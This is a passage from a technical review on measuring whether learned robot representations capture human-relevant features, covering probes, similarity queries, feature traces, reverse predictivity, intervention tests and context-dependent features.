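A ridge penalty makes the score depend on the representation's scale. If a representation contains only x₁ and the experimenter fits the probe to 1,000 examples with a penalty of 10, the squared error is about 0.001. If the representation contains x₁/100 instead, the probe needs weights 100 times as large, but the penalty keeps them close to zero, and the error rises to 0.083, the same as guessing the average. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance before fitting prevents this.

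### Comparing a learned feature directly with the true one

A probe is unnecessary when the robot learns one named feature at a time. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes teaching features to a robot arm with *feature traces*. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person starts the gripper directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. The feature should decrease at every step, so a trace of 31 positions gives 465 ordered pairs for training a small network. Training also pushes the network to give the same value at the start of every trace, and likewise at the end.

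They then tested the learned feature at 10,000 positions sampled evenly from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. The error was simply the average squared difference between the learned value and the true value:

Direct error = (1/N) Σ (learned value − true value)²

This is a stricter test than a probe because nothing corrects the learned feature's scale, offset or direction. If the true feature is x₁ from the worked example, the two errors are:

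| Learned feature | Error with a linear probe | Direct error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁/2 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 1 − x₁ | 0 | 0.333 |
| x₁² | 0.005 | 0.033 |
| Brightness | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The direct error is twice as high for 1 − x₁ as for brightness, even though 1 − x₁ determines x₁ exactly and brightness carries no information about it. The direct comparison is fair only if the learned and true features follow the same conventions, such as whether the "laptop" feature measures closeness to the laptop or distance from it.

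The formula used to define the true feature matters for probes too. In the 2022 extension of this work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues define the laptop feature as max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres. It is highest directly above the laptop and zero from 30 cm outwards, because the person doesn't care about differences beyond that. If all distances from 0 to 1 m are equally common, a linear probe on a representation consisting of the exact distance explains only 56% of the variation in this feature. The same representation would score perfectly if the experimenter defined the feature as plain distance.

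Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues divide the direct error by the average error of untrained networks, so a score of 1 means no better than the average untrained network. This baseline can be too easy to beat. If the untrained networks output values near 0 and the true feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their squared error is about 1/3. A network that learned only to output 0.5 everywhere would have an error of 1/12 and a score of 0.25, which looks like a large improvement. Also reporting the error from always guessing the average would make this problem visible.

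To compare whole reward functions, they instead rescale each reward's values to run from 0 to 1 before computing the squared error, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. Rescaling removes these differences in scale and offset, but the error still penalises a reward with the wrong sign, which would make the robot seek out what the person wants it to avoid.

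## What have comparisons with ground-truth features found?

Representations trained on people's judgements about features tend to predict those features better than representations trained on unlabelled data or on preferences. In simulations they also help a robot learn new preferences, but with real people this benefit has been much smaller. No study seems to have measured both action prediction error and feature prediction error on the same representations, using features that people care about.

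### Teaching a representation through similarity

*SIRL* shows a person three movements of the robot arm and asks which two are most similar. Bobu, Liu and colleagues reason that two movements seem similar to a person when the features that matter are similar, even if the arm takes very different paths. They ask for a comparison because people are better at comparing movements than at rating similarity on a scale.

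Each answer identifies a similar pair, P₁ and P₂, and an odd one out, N. Training moves the representations of the pair closer together and pushes N away from both. If d is the squared distance between two representations, the loss for one answer is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0)

The margin α sets how much farther away N must be before the loss reaches zero. Suppose α is 1, P₁ and P₂ are 1 apart, and N is 4 from P₁ but only 1.5 from P₂. The first term is then 0 and the second is 0.5, so training continues to separate N from P₂.

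The simulated person's answers depend on all four features. If a network reproduced the distances between feature vectors exactly, its representation would be the feature vector, possibly rotated, reflected or shifted, and the feature prediction error would be zero. Similarity queries therefore train the network on almost exactly what this error measures, although the answers show only which distances are smaller, not how large they are.

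Bobu, Liu and colleagues tested the method in two environments. The first is a 5 × 5 grid with a laptop and two obstacles. Each movement consists of nine positions and the final angle of the carried object, or 19 numbers in total. The person cares about the distances to the laptop and to each obstacle, and about the absolute value of the angle. The second is the simulated arm, which has 2,037 input numbers and four features.

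They compared SIRL with four other ways of producing a six-number representation:

- An autoencoder learns to compress movements and reconstruct them, without any human input.
- A single-preference network learns from one simulated person, who gives all four features equal weight and chooses the better of two movements.
- A multiple-preference network learns from the choices of 10 or 50 simulated people with different weights.
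- A random network receives no training.

SIRL and the preference networks received the same number of queries, from 100 to 1,000. But a similarity query has three possible answers and a preference query has two, so each similarity answer can carry up to 1.6 times as much information.

In the grid world, SIRL had a lower feature prediction error than every alternative, whether or not it started from a trained autoencoder. On the arm, both versions also had lower errors than the alternatives once they had enough answers, and the version that started from scratch did better than the one that started from the autoencoder. Bobu, Liu and colleagues think the autoencoder had difficulty learning a useful starting point because the arm's input is large and the parts of that input are strongly correlated.

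The result for the arm is more convincing than the result for the grid robot. If the grid robot always starts and finishes in the same corners and moves one square at a time, it has only 70 possible paths, and the seven angles bring the total to 490 possible movements. A thousand queries contain 3,000 movements, so the network would have seen nearly every test movement during training. The arm's queries come from a collection built on 10,000 start and goal positions, so most of its test movements would be new.

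### Does a lower error help the robot learn preferences?

*Test preference accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs of movements in which a learned reward function gives the higher score to the movement the person prefers. Random guessing gives 50%.

To measure it, Bobu, Liu and colleagues created 20 new simulated people with different weights on the four features. For each person, a neural network learned a reward function from the representation and 10 to 190 of that person's choices. It assumed that the probability of choosing movement A over movement B is

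P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the reward. If A's reward is 0.6 higher, for example, the person chooses A about 65% of the time.

Like action prediction error, this measure compares predictions with a person's choices. But ties affect it much less, because the person has seen both options and said which is better, and because two randomly chosen arm movements rarely have exactly the same reward.

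With 1,000 similarity queries, both versions of SIRL had higher test preference accuracy than all the alternatives in both environments. With 100 queries on the arm, the version without an autoencoder performed no better than random, and the other version did about as well as the autoencoder alone. In the grid world, 100 queries were enough.

Feature prediction error and test preference accuracy mostly favoured the same methods. On the arm, SIRL without an autoencoder was best on both. But in the grid world, starting from an autoencoder improved preference accuracy and barely changed feature prediction error. The reward network is nonlinear, so it may have used information that the linear probe missed.

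### Why an untrained network can beat a trained one

The random network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. In the grid world, for example, it had a lower feature prediction error than the network trained on the choices of 50 people.

Part of the reason may be that preferences reveal only a weighted sum of the features. A representation containing only the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ can predict every choice of a person who weights all four features equally, but if the features are independent and have equal variance, it explains only a quarter of the variance in each one. The feature prediction error is then 75% of what a probe would get by always guessing the average.

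Learning from several people can solve this problem because their weights differ. In principle, four people are enough to recover four features, as long as no one's weights are a combination of the others'. But dividing 1,000 queries among 50 people leaves only 20 for each, while 10 people would get 100 each. In the grid world, the network trained on 10 people's preferences had a lower feature prediction error than the one trained on 50 people's.

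Bobu, Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that the preference networks learned spurious cues. They argue that a representation with the wrong bias can be worse for learning new preferences than an untrained one.

When measuring test preference accuracy, Bobu, Liu and colleagues let every method's representation except SIRL's keep changing while the reward network learned, because the other methods worked better that way. The random network was therefore only a starting point, and its good results don't show that a fixed random representation is enough. SIRL's representation stayed frozen, which makes its higher accuracy more impressive.

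### Ten people instead of a simulated one

For a study with real people, Bobu, Liu and colleagues simplified the arm simulation to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten participants, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries, and the team trained one shared representation on all 1,000 answers.

Each participant then received a scenario with a built-in preference. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen meant the robot should stay high above the table. From each of 100 pairs of movements, the participant chose the one that better fit the scenario's preference. Seventy of the choices trained a reward function and the other 30 tested it, and the researchers repeated this with 50 different splits.

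The shared representation had about half the feature prediction error of a random network (p < 0.0001). It also improved preference accuracy, but by much less than in the earlier simulations. The last column below, calculated from the published test statistics, gives the share of the variation in accuracy that the choice of representation explains:

| Whose choices the reward function had to predict | p-value | Variation explained |
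|---|---|---|
| Participants who helped train the representation | 0.025 | 25% |
| Participants left out of that training | 0.043 | 21% |
| Simulated people | < 0.001 | 47% |

Accuracy was almost the same for participants whose similarity answers were not used to train the representation. This suggests that one group's answers can help a robot learn another person's preferences, at least when experimenters tell everyone which two features to consider.

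Mistakes in the participants' choices probably hid part of the benefit. Suppose a reward function agrees with what a person really wants in a share p of the pairs, and the person independently gives the wrong answer in a share e. The measured accuracy is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If people answer wrongly 20% of the time, a rise in true accuracy from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 68% to 74%. With simulated choices, accuracy was slightly higher and the effect was clearer, which fits this explanation.

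The similarity answers were also noisy. Some participants said movements looked similar from one viewpoint but not from another, because the screen showed a three-dimensional scene in two dimensions. Others found it hard to weigh the two features against each other. If someone paid more attention to the laptop than to the table, the representation would stretch along laptop distance. A linear probe can correct for stretching, but it can't recover a feature that participants ignored completely.

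### Teaching one feature at a time

Feature traces give the robot more direct information than similarity queries, because each trace teaches a single named feature. In the 2022 study of this method, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues had an expert teach six features to a real robot arm. Four traces were enough for the robot to learn height above the table and distance from a laptop well.

More complicated features needed more traces. The hardest feature to learn was strong above either of two objects and weaker between them. The network learned its general shape but not its details. It did better with a smaller set of inputs, which suggests that irrelevant inputs were interfering with learning.

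Irrelevant inputs also made the other features harder to learn. The network struggled to learn from positions and orientations together, so the researchers gave it only positions for some features and only orientations for others. That choice requires knowing roughly what the feature is before the robot learns it, so the low errors don't show that the method can pick out the relevant inputs by itself.

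Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in an online simulator, using 10 traces per feature. Their features had much lower errors than untrained networks, and the difference from expert-taught features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). With so few people, this doesn't establish that novices taught as well as experts.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues also tested whether these features helped the robot learn a reward function. The alternative was a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, without separate lessons about the missing features. They measured each method's error against the true reward function:

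| What the robot had to learn | With expert-taught features | With participant-taught features |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Lower error than the alternative | Lower error than the alternative |
| Every feature | Lower error in most cases | No reliable difference |

The alternative always had expert demonstrations from the real arm, so the participants' features were at a disadvantage in both rows. Those features still helped when only one feature was missing, but they did not reliably help when the robot had to combine several.

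Arithmetic may explain part of this difference. Suppose every feature has variance v and the same weight, and each taught feature has a squared error of e, independent of the others. If the robot is given one of two relevant features exactly and learns the other, the reward has a squared error of e and a variance of 2v. If it learns all three relevant features, the squared error is 3e and the variance is 3v. Relative to the variance in reward, the error is twice as large in the second case. The difference could be larger still if a participant misjudged distances on the screen in the same way for every feature.

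A more accurate reward function didn't always lead to better movements. When experts had taught every feature, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues planned movements with both learned reward functions and scored them with the true one. Across tasks with one, two and three features, they found no significant difference between the methods until they excluded the one-feature task, which was easy enough for both.

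In *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration*, Ngui, McBeth and colleagues (2024) repeated the feature lessons with a different robot arm. They gave 20 traces per feature on the physical robot and another 20 on a virtual copy seen through a headset. The physical and virtual traces led to similar errors for height above the table and distance from a person. The error for the laptop feature was lower with the headset, which displayed a translucent column above the laptop to show where a trace should start. The researchers supplied all the traces themselves, so the study doesn't test how well other people can teach.

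Ngui and colleagues' result for distance from a person also shows how the "ground truth" can be wrong. Both learned versions of the feature covered a wider area around the person than the researchers' formula did. They suggest that the person giving the traces wanted the robot to stay farther away than the distance set in the formula. If so, some of the measured error comes from the formula, and the robot learned the person's feature more accurately than its score indicates.

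### Comparing different kinds of representation

Bobu, Peng and colleagues compare the results of three studies that measured alignment: the *SIRL* study, the feature trace study, and one by Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022). The third study compared raw observations with a representation learned from human task data and from tasks that need no human labels. In the best case, the learned representation was 60% better aligned.

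Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that more direct human supervision usually produces better alignment if there is enough of it and it isn't too noisy. In the feature-trace study, good features had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but this advantage disappeared when the features were noisy. In the *SIRL* data, a representation trained on too few similarity answers was poorly aligned. The autoencoder did better than raw observations in the grid world, but on the arm it was about as good or slightly worse.

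The "third" compares errors in learned reward functions rather than measuring how well a probe can recover human features. The robot also learned from feature traces in one case and from demonstrations alone in the other, so the improvement reflects the teaching method as well as the representation.

When Bobu, Peng and colleagues replot the results from *SIRL*, they include raw observations, which the original study does not list among its alternatives. Their alignment formula also penalises the arm's raw input for its size, so a lower alignment score doesn't necessarily mean that a probe predicts the features less accurately.

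### Probes of newer robot systems

Recent studies have applied similar probes to larger systems, but they look for information other than human features. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) trained two separate representations for simulated robots, one meant to capture the dynamics, such as friction, and the other the goal, such as a target speed. Training brought situations with the same dynamics but different goals closer together in the dynamics representation, and situations with the same goal but different dynamics closer together in the goal representation.

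They then froze both representations and trained small two-layer networks to predict the dynamics and the goal from each:

| Representation | Accuracy for dynamics (chance: 20%) | Accuracy for goal (chance: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 94.8% | 43.6% |
| Goal | 34.5% | 97.1% |

Each representation predicts its own factor much better than the other factor. The high scores are unsurprising because each encoder receives the label of its own factor as an input. The lower scores are still above chance, so each representation contains some information it was meant to leave out. Gui and colleagues attribute this mainly to their training loss, which allows some similarity between situations that should be separate.

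Separating the representations appears to help robots behave well in new combinations of dynamics and goals. In three simulated locomotion environments, robots with separate representations earned 93% to 96% of an expert's reward, compared with 27% to 59% for robots with a combined representation. Gui and colleagues didn't report probe results for the combined version, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the information the probes measured.

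Their method is also a useful addition to feature prediction error, which only detects missing features. A probe for something the representation should exclude, such as the colour of the tablecloth, can show whether irrelevant information remains.

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) probed vision-language-action models, robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions. These models learn by imitation and are not trained to estimate whether an attempt will succeed.

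The probe's target was 0 throughout a failed attempt and rose towards 1 as the robot approached the end of a successful one. This target describes outcomes rather than human features, so the results don't show whether the models represent anything like laptop distance.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues fitted linear probes to 311,719 moments from 1,400 simulated attempts. They tested the probes on new attempts at familiar tasks and, separately, on unfamiliar tasks. The table gives R² for the best part of each model:

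| Source of the representation | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| CLIP, a model of images and text | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0, a robot policy | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Most of the trained models did better than a random projection, but not by a wide margin.

Pi0 is the exception. Zhang, Nie and colleagues suggest that it lost information about outcomes because its representation is heavily specialised for generating actions. This would fit the idea that a representation can predict actions well without containing what people use to judge a situation. However, the best-performing part of Pi0 on unfamiliar tasks, with an R² of only 0.07, was its vision encoder, which processes images before the model generates any actions. Specialisation for actions alone can't easily explain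 such a low score. The comparison also involves only one such model and doesn't include its action prediction error.

A probe could have performed well by detecting the task or how much time had passed. To rule this out, Zhang, Nie and colleagues compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step. Probes on Pi0.5 gave the higher score to the moment with the better outcome in about 92% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

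The probes transferred poorly in RobotWin, another set of simulated tasks. A probe on Pi0.5's vision encoder had an R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks but −0.85 on unfamiliar ones, much worse than always guessing the average. A probe's score can therefore depend heavily on whether the test situations resemble those used to fit it. The same could happen with human features if an experimenter fitted a probe in one kitchen and used it in another.

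Zhang, Nie and colleagues also used the probe to help Pi0.5 choose between 16 possible action sequences. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate was 44.3%, compared with 33.7% when choosing at random from the same sequences and 26.7% with the model's usual method. But the selection procedure first tried every sequence in a simulator and also used the simulator's rewards and success signals, so the improvement can't be credited to the probe alone.

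### The direct comparison is missing

None of these studies measures how well the same representation predicts both a person's actions and that person's features. *SIRL* measures feature prediction error and preference accuracy but includes no demonstrations, so it has no actions to predict.

The closest match is *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026), which learns a representation of how an individual acts across situations. It reports both action prediction error and the accuracy of a linear probe, but the probe identifies which policy produced the behaviour rather than the features that the policy depends on.

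In one set of comparisons, the study's own method had the best probe accuracy as the recordings became longer and more numerous, but its action error was about the same as that of other methods. According to the study, a predictor can get a low action error from recent history or common actions, even if its representation doesn't distinguish between policies. These results are direct evidence that the two measures can distinguish representations differently, but they don't show how often this happens when the probe's target is a human feature.

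*Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026) compares two related errors as losses for training a robot rather than as ways of evaluating it. A network estimates the physical state of the scene from camera images and passes the estimate to a fixed expert policy. One loss penalises errors in the estimated state and weights every coordinate equally. The other penalises differences between the resulting action and the expert's action, so it gives more weight to errors that change what the robot does.

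Adding the action loss to the state loss raised performance from 28.9% to 64.1% on one task with a tray, but only from 90.0% to 92.7% on another. A state estimate with a small average error can evidently still contain mistakes that matter a great deal for control. Training on the action loss alone could also fail. Different states can in principle lead to the same expert action, so matching the action doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of the state. But in the task where the study examined this failure, the evidence suggested that the cause was difficulty optimising the network.

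## When does a low feature prediction error fail to show a match?

A feature prediction error close to zero means that a simple model recovered the features on the experimenter's list from the representation, in the situations the experimenter sampled. A robot that uses this representation to make decisions may still carry hot coffee over a laptop.

### The representation contains too much

Feature prediction error doesn't penalise surplus information. A representation can include the mug's distances from a bowl, a lamp and a vase as well as from the laptop and still score perfectly. But a robot using this representation to learn from a few demonstrations may rely on any distance that happens to fit them. Raw observations are the extreme case, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues point out that learning reliably from them would take a very large and varied set of human data.

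Penalizing the number of dimensions discourages surplus information but doesn't show which information is surplus. Reversing the prediction is more informative because it measures how well the person's features predict each number in the representation. Muzellec and Kar (2025) introduced this check in *Reverse Predictivity* to compare artificial neural networks with monkey brains. The networks predicted the neurons' activity much better than the neurons predicted the networks' activity. Predictions between monkeys' brains were about equally good in both directions, so the imbalance reflects a real difference between networks and brains.

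Their combined score is the harmonic mean of the variation explained in each direction:

Combined = 2 · R²_forward · R²_reverse / (R²_forward + R²_reverse)

The same formula works for human features. If a person cares about two independent features, x₁ and x₂, four representations would score as follows:

| Representation | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
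| (x₁, x₂, brightness) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| (x₁, x₂, ten irrelevant numbers) | 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| (x₁) | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

The feature prediction error is zero for the first three, and only the reverse direction separates them.

Training can reduce the surplus. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained an image model to concentrate its variation in fewer dimensions. The share of the model's variation that monkey neurons could predict rose from 12% to 29%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting the neurons, but the combined score rose from about 20% to 31%.

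The reverse check counts everything missing from the list as surplus, so a low score doesn't always indicate a fault. A robot needs to know which side the laptop is on to steer around it, but laptop distance doesn't predict the side. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found a similar problem in simple linear networks, where a representation specialised for the task predicted a general-purpose one poorly even when both networks computed the same function. The experimenter should therefore add to the list whatever the robot needs in order to act, run the reverse check, and then look at what the unexplained numbers contain.

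### The robot doesn't use the feature

A probe may recover laptop distance from a policy's internal activations even if the policy's later layers ignore it.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found this kind of gap in robots that follow written instructions. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within reach. In simulation, four policies went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, the two policies they tested went for the requested object in 10.8% and 4.2% of trials. Yet linear probes on these two policies identified the requested object almost perfectly.

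The probes read the activations for the words of the instruction, so it isn't surprising that they could recover the object's name. But the result rules out the possibility that the policies had lost the name. Jiang and colleagues suggest instead that robot datasets often pair each scene with a single target, so a policy can learn which object to pick up from the scene alone.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but replacing those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could recover little about the count.

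The remedy is to change the feature inside the representation and watch what the robot does. One way is to swap the feature's value between two scenes. Let v be the direction that the probe uses to read laptop distance, scaled to length 1. The experimenter takes the representation of a base scene, where the mug is 50 cm from the laptop, and gives it the value of a source scene, where the mug is 10 cm away:

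z′ = z_base + (v·z_source − v·z_base) v

If the policy uses this direction, the robot should now move as if the laptop were 10 cm away.

The result depends on how the experimenter fitted the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on a language model's information about when people were born. They swapped the birth-year value between two people and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to the source person's decade:

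| How they chose the direction | Probe's squared error | Squared error in decades after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Training on the swaps themselves | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The error in decades is also 13.7 without any swap, so the direction with the lowest probe error had no useful effect on the model.

The reason is that ordinary regression can put large weights on directions that hardly vary. If σ² is the variance along a direction, cov its covariance with the feature, n the number of examples and λ the ridge penalty, the weight is

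w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Ordinary regression (λ = 0) can give a large weight to a direction that is unrelated to the feature, because the two still have a small covariance by chance. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the feature has a standard deviation of 1. The direction's weight is typically about 0.01 if its standard deviation is 1, but about 10 if its standard deviation is 0.001. The large weight barely affects the probe's predictions, because the direction hardly varies, but it makes the swap act almost entirely on a direction that the model doesn't use. A ridge penalty of 10 reduces this weight to about 0.01.

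Testing the probe on new examples doesn't always expose this. It did in the language model, where the error of ordinary regression rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones. But in a small network that Emneby and colleagues also tested, ordinary regression had less than a tenth of ridge regression's error on new examples, and swaps along its direction still did almost nothing. They recommend choosing the ridge penalty by how well the swaps work. This conflicts with the earlier advice to rescale every dimension to the same variance, which makes ridge scores comparable but amplifies the dimensions that hardly vary, so an experimenter may need one probe for the score and another for the swaps.

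A failed swap is also weaker evidence than a successful one. If a representation stores laptop distance in two places, the policy may use the copy that the experimenter didn't swap. Removing a direction has the same problem. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses removal to check whether robot policies use what its probes find, but *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction doesn't test whether a feature is necessary. Fitting a new probe after the removal shows whether a second copy remains.

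A successful swap needs a comparison too, because a large enough change to any part of a network can disrupt its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) therefore also intervened on randomly chosen features. It concluded that many of the features its probes relied on reflected a language model's behaviour but did not cause it.

Whether it matters that a policy doesn't use a feature depends on what the representation is for. If a robot is about to carry full mugs, the experimenter needs to know that its policy uses laptop distance. But *SIRL* produces representations for learning new preferences later. The robot may later need a feature that it ignores while carrying an empty mug, so for that purpose the feature only has to be easy to read from the representation.

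### The probe does the work itself

A powerful enough probe can compute the distance between the gripper and the laptop from their coordinates, so a low error may come from the probe rather than the representation.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the representation. Their probes labelled words with parts of speech, such as noun or verb. In the *control task*, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

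A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy may therefore have come from its greater capacity to memorise.

Selectivity can also change which representation looks better. A linear probe was more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 compared with 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe memorise their labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) confirmed that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity doesn't isolate the probe's contribution.

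Control tasks suit words because the same word appears in both the training and test data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that it is less clear how to apply them to anything larger, even sentences. Robot movements rarely repeat exactly. If every test movement is new, no probe can guess its random label, so a probe that computes laptop distance from coordinates will fail the control task and pass the real one. It will look highly selective even though it computed the distance itself, because random labels detect memorising but not computing.

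Two other checks would detect a probe that computes the feature itself instead of finding it in the representation. The first fits the same probe to the raw observations. If the error is just as low, the representation has not made the feature any easier to recover. The second replaces laptop distance with the distance to an arbitrary empty spot on the table. A probe that predicts both equally well is probably computing them from coordinates, because distance to the empty spot is not a feature people care about.

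Researchers now adapt their controls to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a language model's intermediate states would lead to a successful answer. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect predictions score 1.

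The same control would work for robots. Suppose the mug usually passes the laptop halfway through its movement, so that the stage of the movement alone explains 70% of the variation in laptop distance. A probe that detects only the stage would get an R² of 0.70, so a probe with a seemingly good R² of 0.75 would be only 0.05 better. Shuffling laptop distances among moments at the same stage would reveal how small the difference is.

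*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines several controls. It uses a regularised linear probe, tests it on types of scenario absent from the training data, and compares it with probes on shuffled labels and on a random compression of the representation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), however, argues that control tasks are unnecessary for a single linear layer tested on words it has never encountered. That argument also covers the usual version of feature prediction error, as long as the test movements are new.

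These controls apply to probes that succeed. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Features that vary together in the test

Suppose a person cares about the mug's distance from a laptop, x₁, and from a phone, x₂, but the representation contains only x₁. In the kitchens used for the test, the phone nearly always lies beside the laptop, so the two distances have a correlation of 0.95. If both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the best linear prediction of phone distance is 0.95x₁. In a new kitchen where the correlation is r and the averages and variances are the same, this prediction has an error of

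E(x₂ − 0.95x₁)² = 1 + 0.95² − 2 · 0.95 · r

| Correlation in the new kitchen | Error on phone distance | Average over both features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, as in the test | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| −0.95 | 3.71 | 1.85 |

Always guessing the average would give an error of 1 on phone distance. The representation therefore appears to contain both features in the test, but once the phone moves, the probe does worse than guessing the average. Holding out 20% of the movements doesn't reveal this failure, because the held-out movements come from the same kitchens as the movements used for training.

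Existing data are enough to detect the problem. Laptop distance alone explains about 90% of the variation in phone distance, leaving a variance of 0.0975. The probe's error on phone distance is also 0.0975, so the representation contains no information about the phone beyond what laptop distance provides. Comparing the error with this leftover variance instead of the full variance would reduce the probe's R² on phone distance from 0.90 to 0.

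The more thorough remedy is to vary the features independently in the test. For their probes, Jiang and colleagues paired each of ten simulated scenes with each of the six objects in it, which gave 60 cases. They could then test for the requested object and the scene separately, even though the two were correlated in the policies' training data.

Even a feature that someone taught the robot directly can depend on the wrong object. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while a vase stood on it. If the laptop later moves and the vase stays, the robot cannot determine which of the two to avoid. The paper distinguishes this fault from a missing feature because a missing feature requires new lessons from the person, while a feature tied to the wrong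 object needs training examples with the objects in different places. If the robot learns a new feature every time, its representation keeps growing and so does the risk of spurious cues.

### Small errors that reverse a choice

Suppose the robot must choose between two movements that pass 0.5 m and 0.2 m from the laptop, and the person prefers the larger distance. One probe predicts 0.8 m and 0.5 m, and another predicts 0.34 m and 0.36 m. The second probe has the lower mean squared error (0.026, compared with 0.09), but it puts the movements in the wrong order.

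The first probe makes the same 0.3 m error on both movements, so the error doesn't affect the choice between them. The second probe is right on average but wrong about the difference between the movements. For any set of options, the mean squared error is the square of the shared error plus the mean square of what is left of each error after subtracting the shared error.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) used this split in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* to study models that predict the result of a robot's actions. The shared error was the larger part in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. But in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part improved the ranking of the actions more than correcting only the shared error. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks. Shared errors can matter in these models because they rank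 actions by the squared distance between the predicted result and a goal. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, shared errors cancel out. Reporting the error on differences between movements that start from the same place would show how well a representation supports choosing between them.

Feature prediction error avoids one problem that Min and colleagues found. When they removed the part of training that keeps a model's representations varied, the model's prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its success also fell on every task. The model was predicting its own representation, which had become nearly constant and so easy to predict. Ground-truth features don't change with the representation, so a nearly constant representation would get a high feature prediction error.

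### The list is wrong or incomplete

All the remedies so far assume that the experimenter has listed the right features, but Bobu, Peng and colleagues consider it impossible to specify in advance everything a person may care about. The list can also include a feature that is irrelevant to the person, in which case a representation that rightly leaves it out gets a worse score than one that includes it.

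A feature can also matter in some situations and not in others. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, use the example of a robot near a stove. When the stove is off, it makes no difference whether the robot is two steps away or ten, but when the stove is hot, distance matters a great deal. They therefore replace a basic feature such as stove distance with a *calibrated feature*, which depends on the basic feature and on the rest of the situation:

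φ′(s) = f(φ(s), s)

A representation can predict every feature on a fixed list and still miss most of what a person minds. Let d be the distance from the stove, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let h be 1 when the stove is hot and 0 when it's off, each half the time. Suppose the person minds being close to a hot stove, measured by h(1 − d). If stove distance is the only listed feature, a representation containing only d has a feature prediction error of zero, but it explains only 20% of the variation in what the person minds. Adding h raises this to 80% with a linear probe. The remaining 20% depends on the product of d and h, which a linear probe can't compute.

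To teach a calibrated feature, a person compares two situations and picks the one in which the robot better respects that feature, or marks them as equal. In tests with simulated people, rewards that used calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate than the best alternative when the robot had only 5 to 10 answers about a new preference.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also asked 12 people to teach a robot how the sharpness of a utensil should affect its distance from a person, and how the heat of a stove should affect its distance from the stove. Without knowing which version was which, the participants then rated the results of the basic feature significantly lower than those of the calibrated versions, even versions trained on only 25 answers.

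The participants also disagreed. For distance from a person, six of the 12 had broadly the same preference, while the other six described five different variants. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five each had their own version. A representation could therefore match the experimenter's formula perfectly and still fit only about half of these people. The study was small, and the researchers grouped the preferences afterwards from participants' descriptions. But it suggests that experimenters should vary the context in the test and report scores for each person's version of a feature as well as an average.

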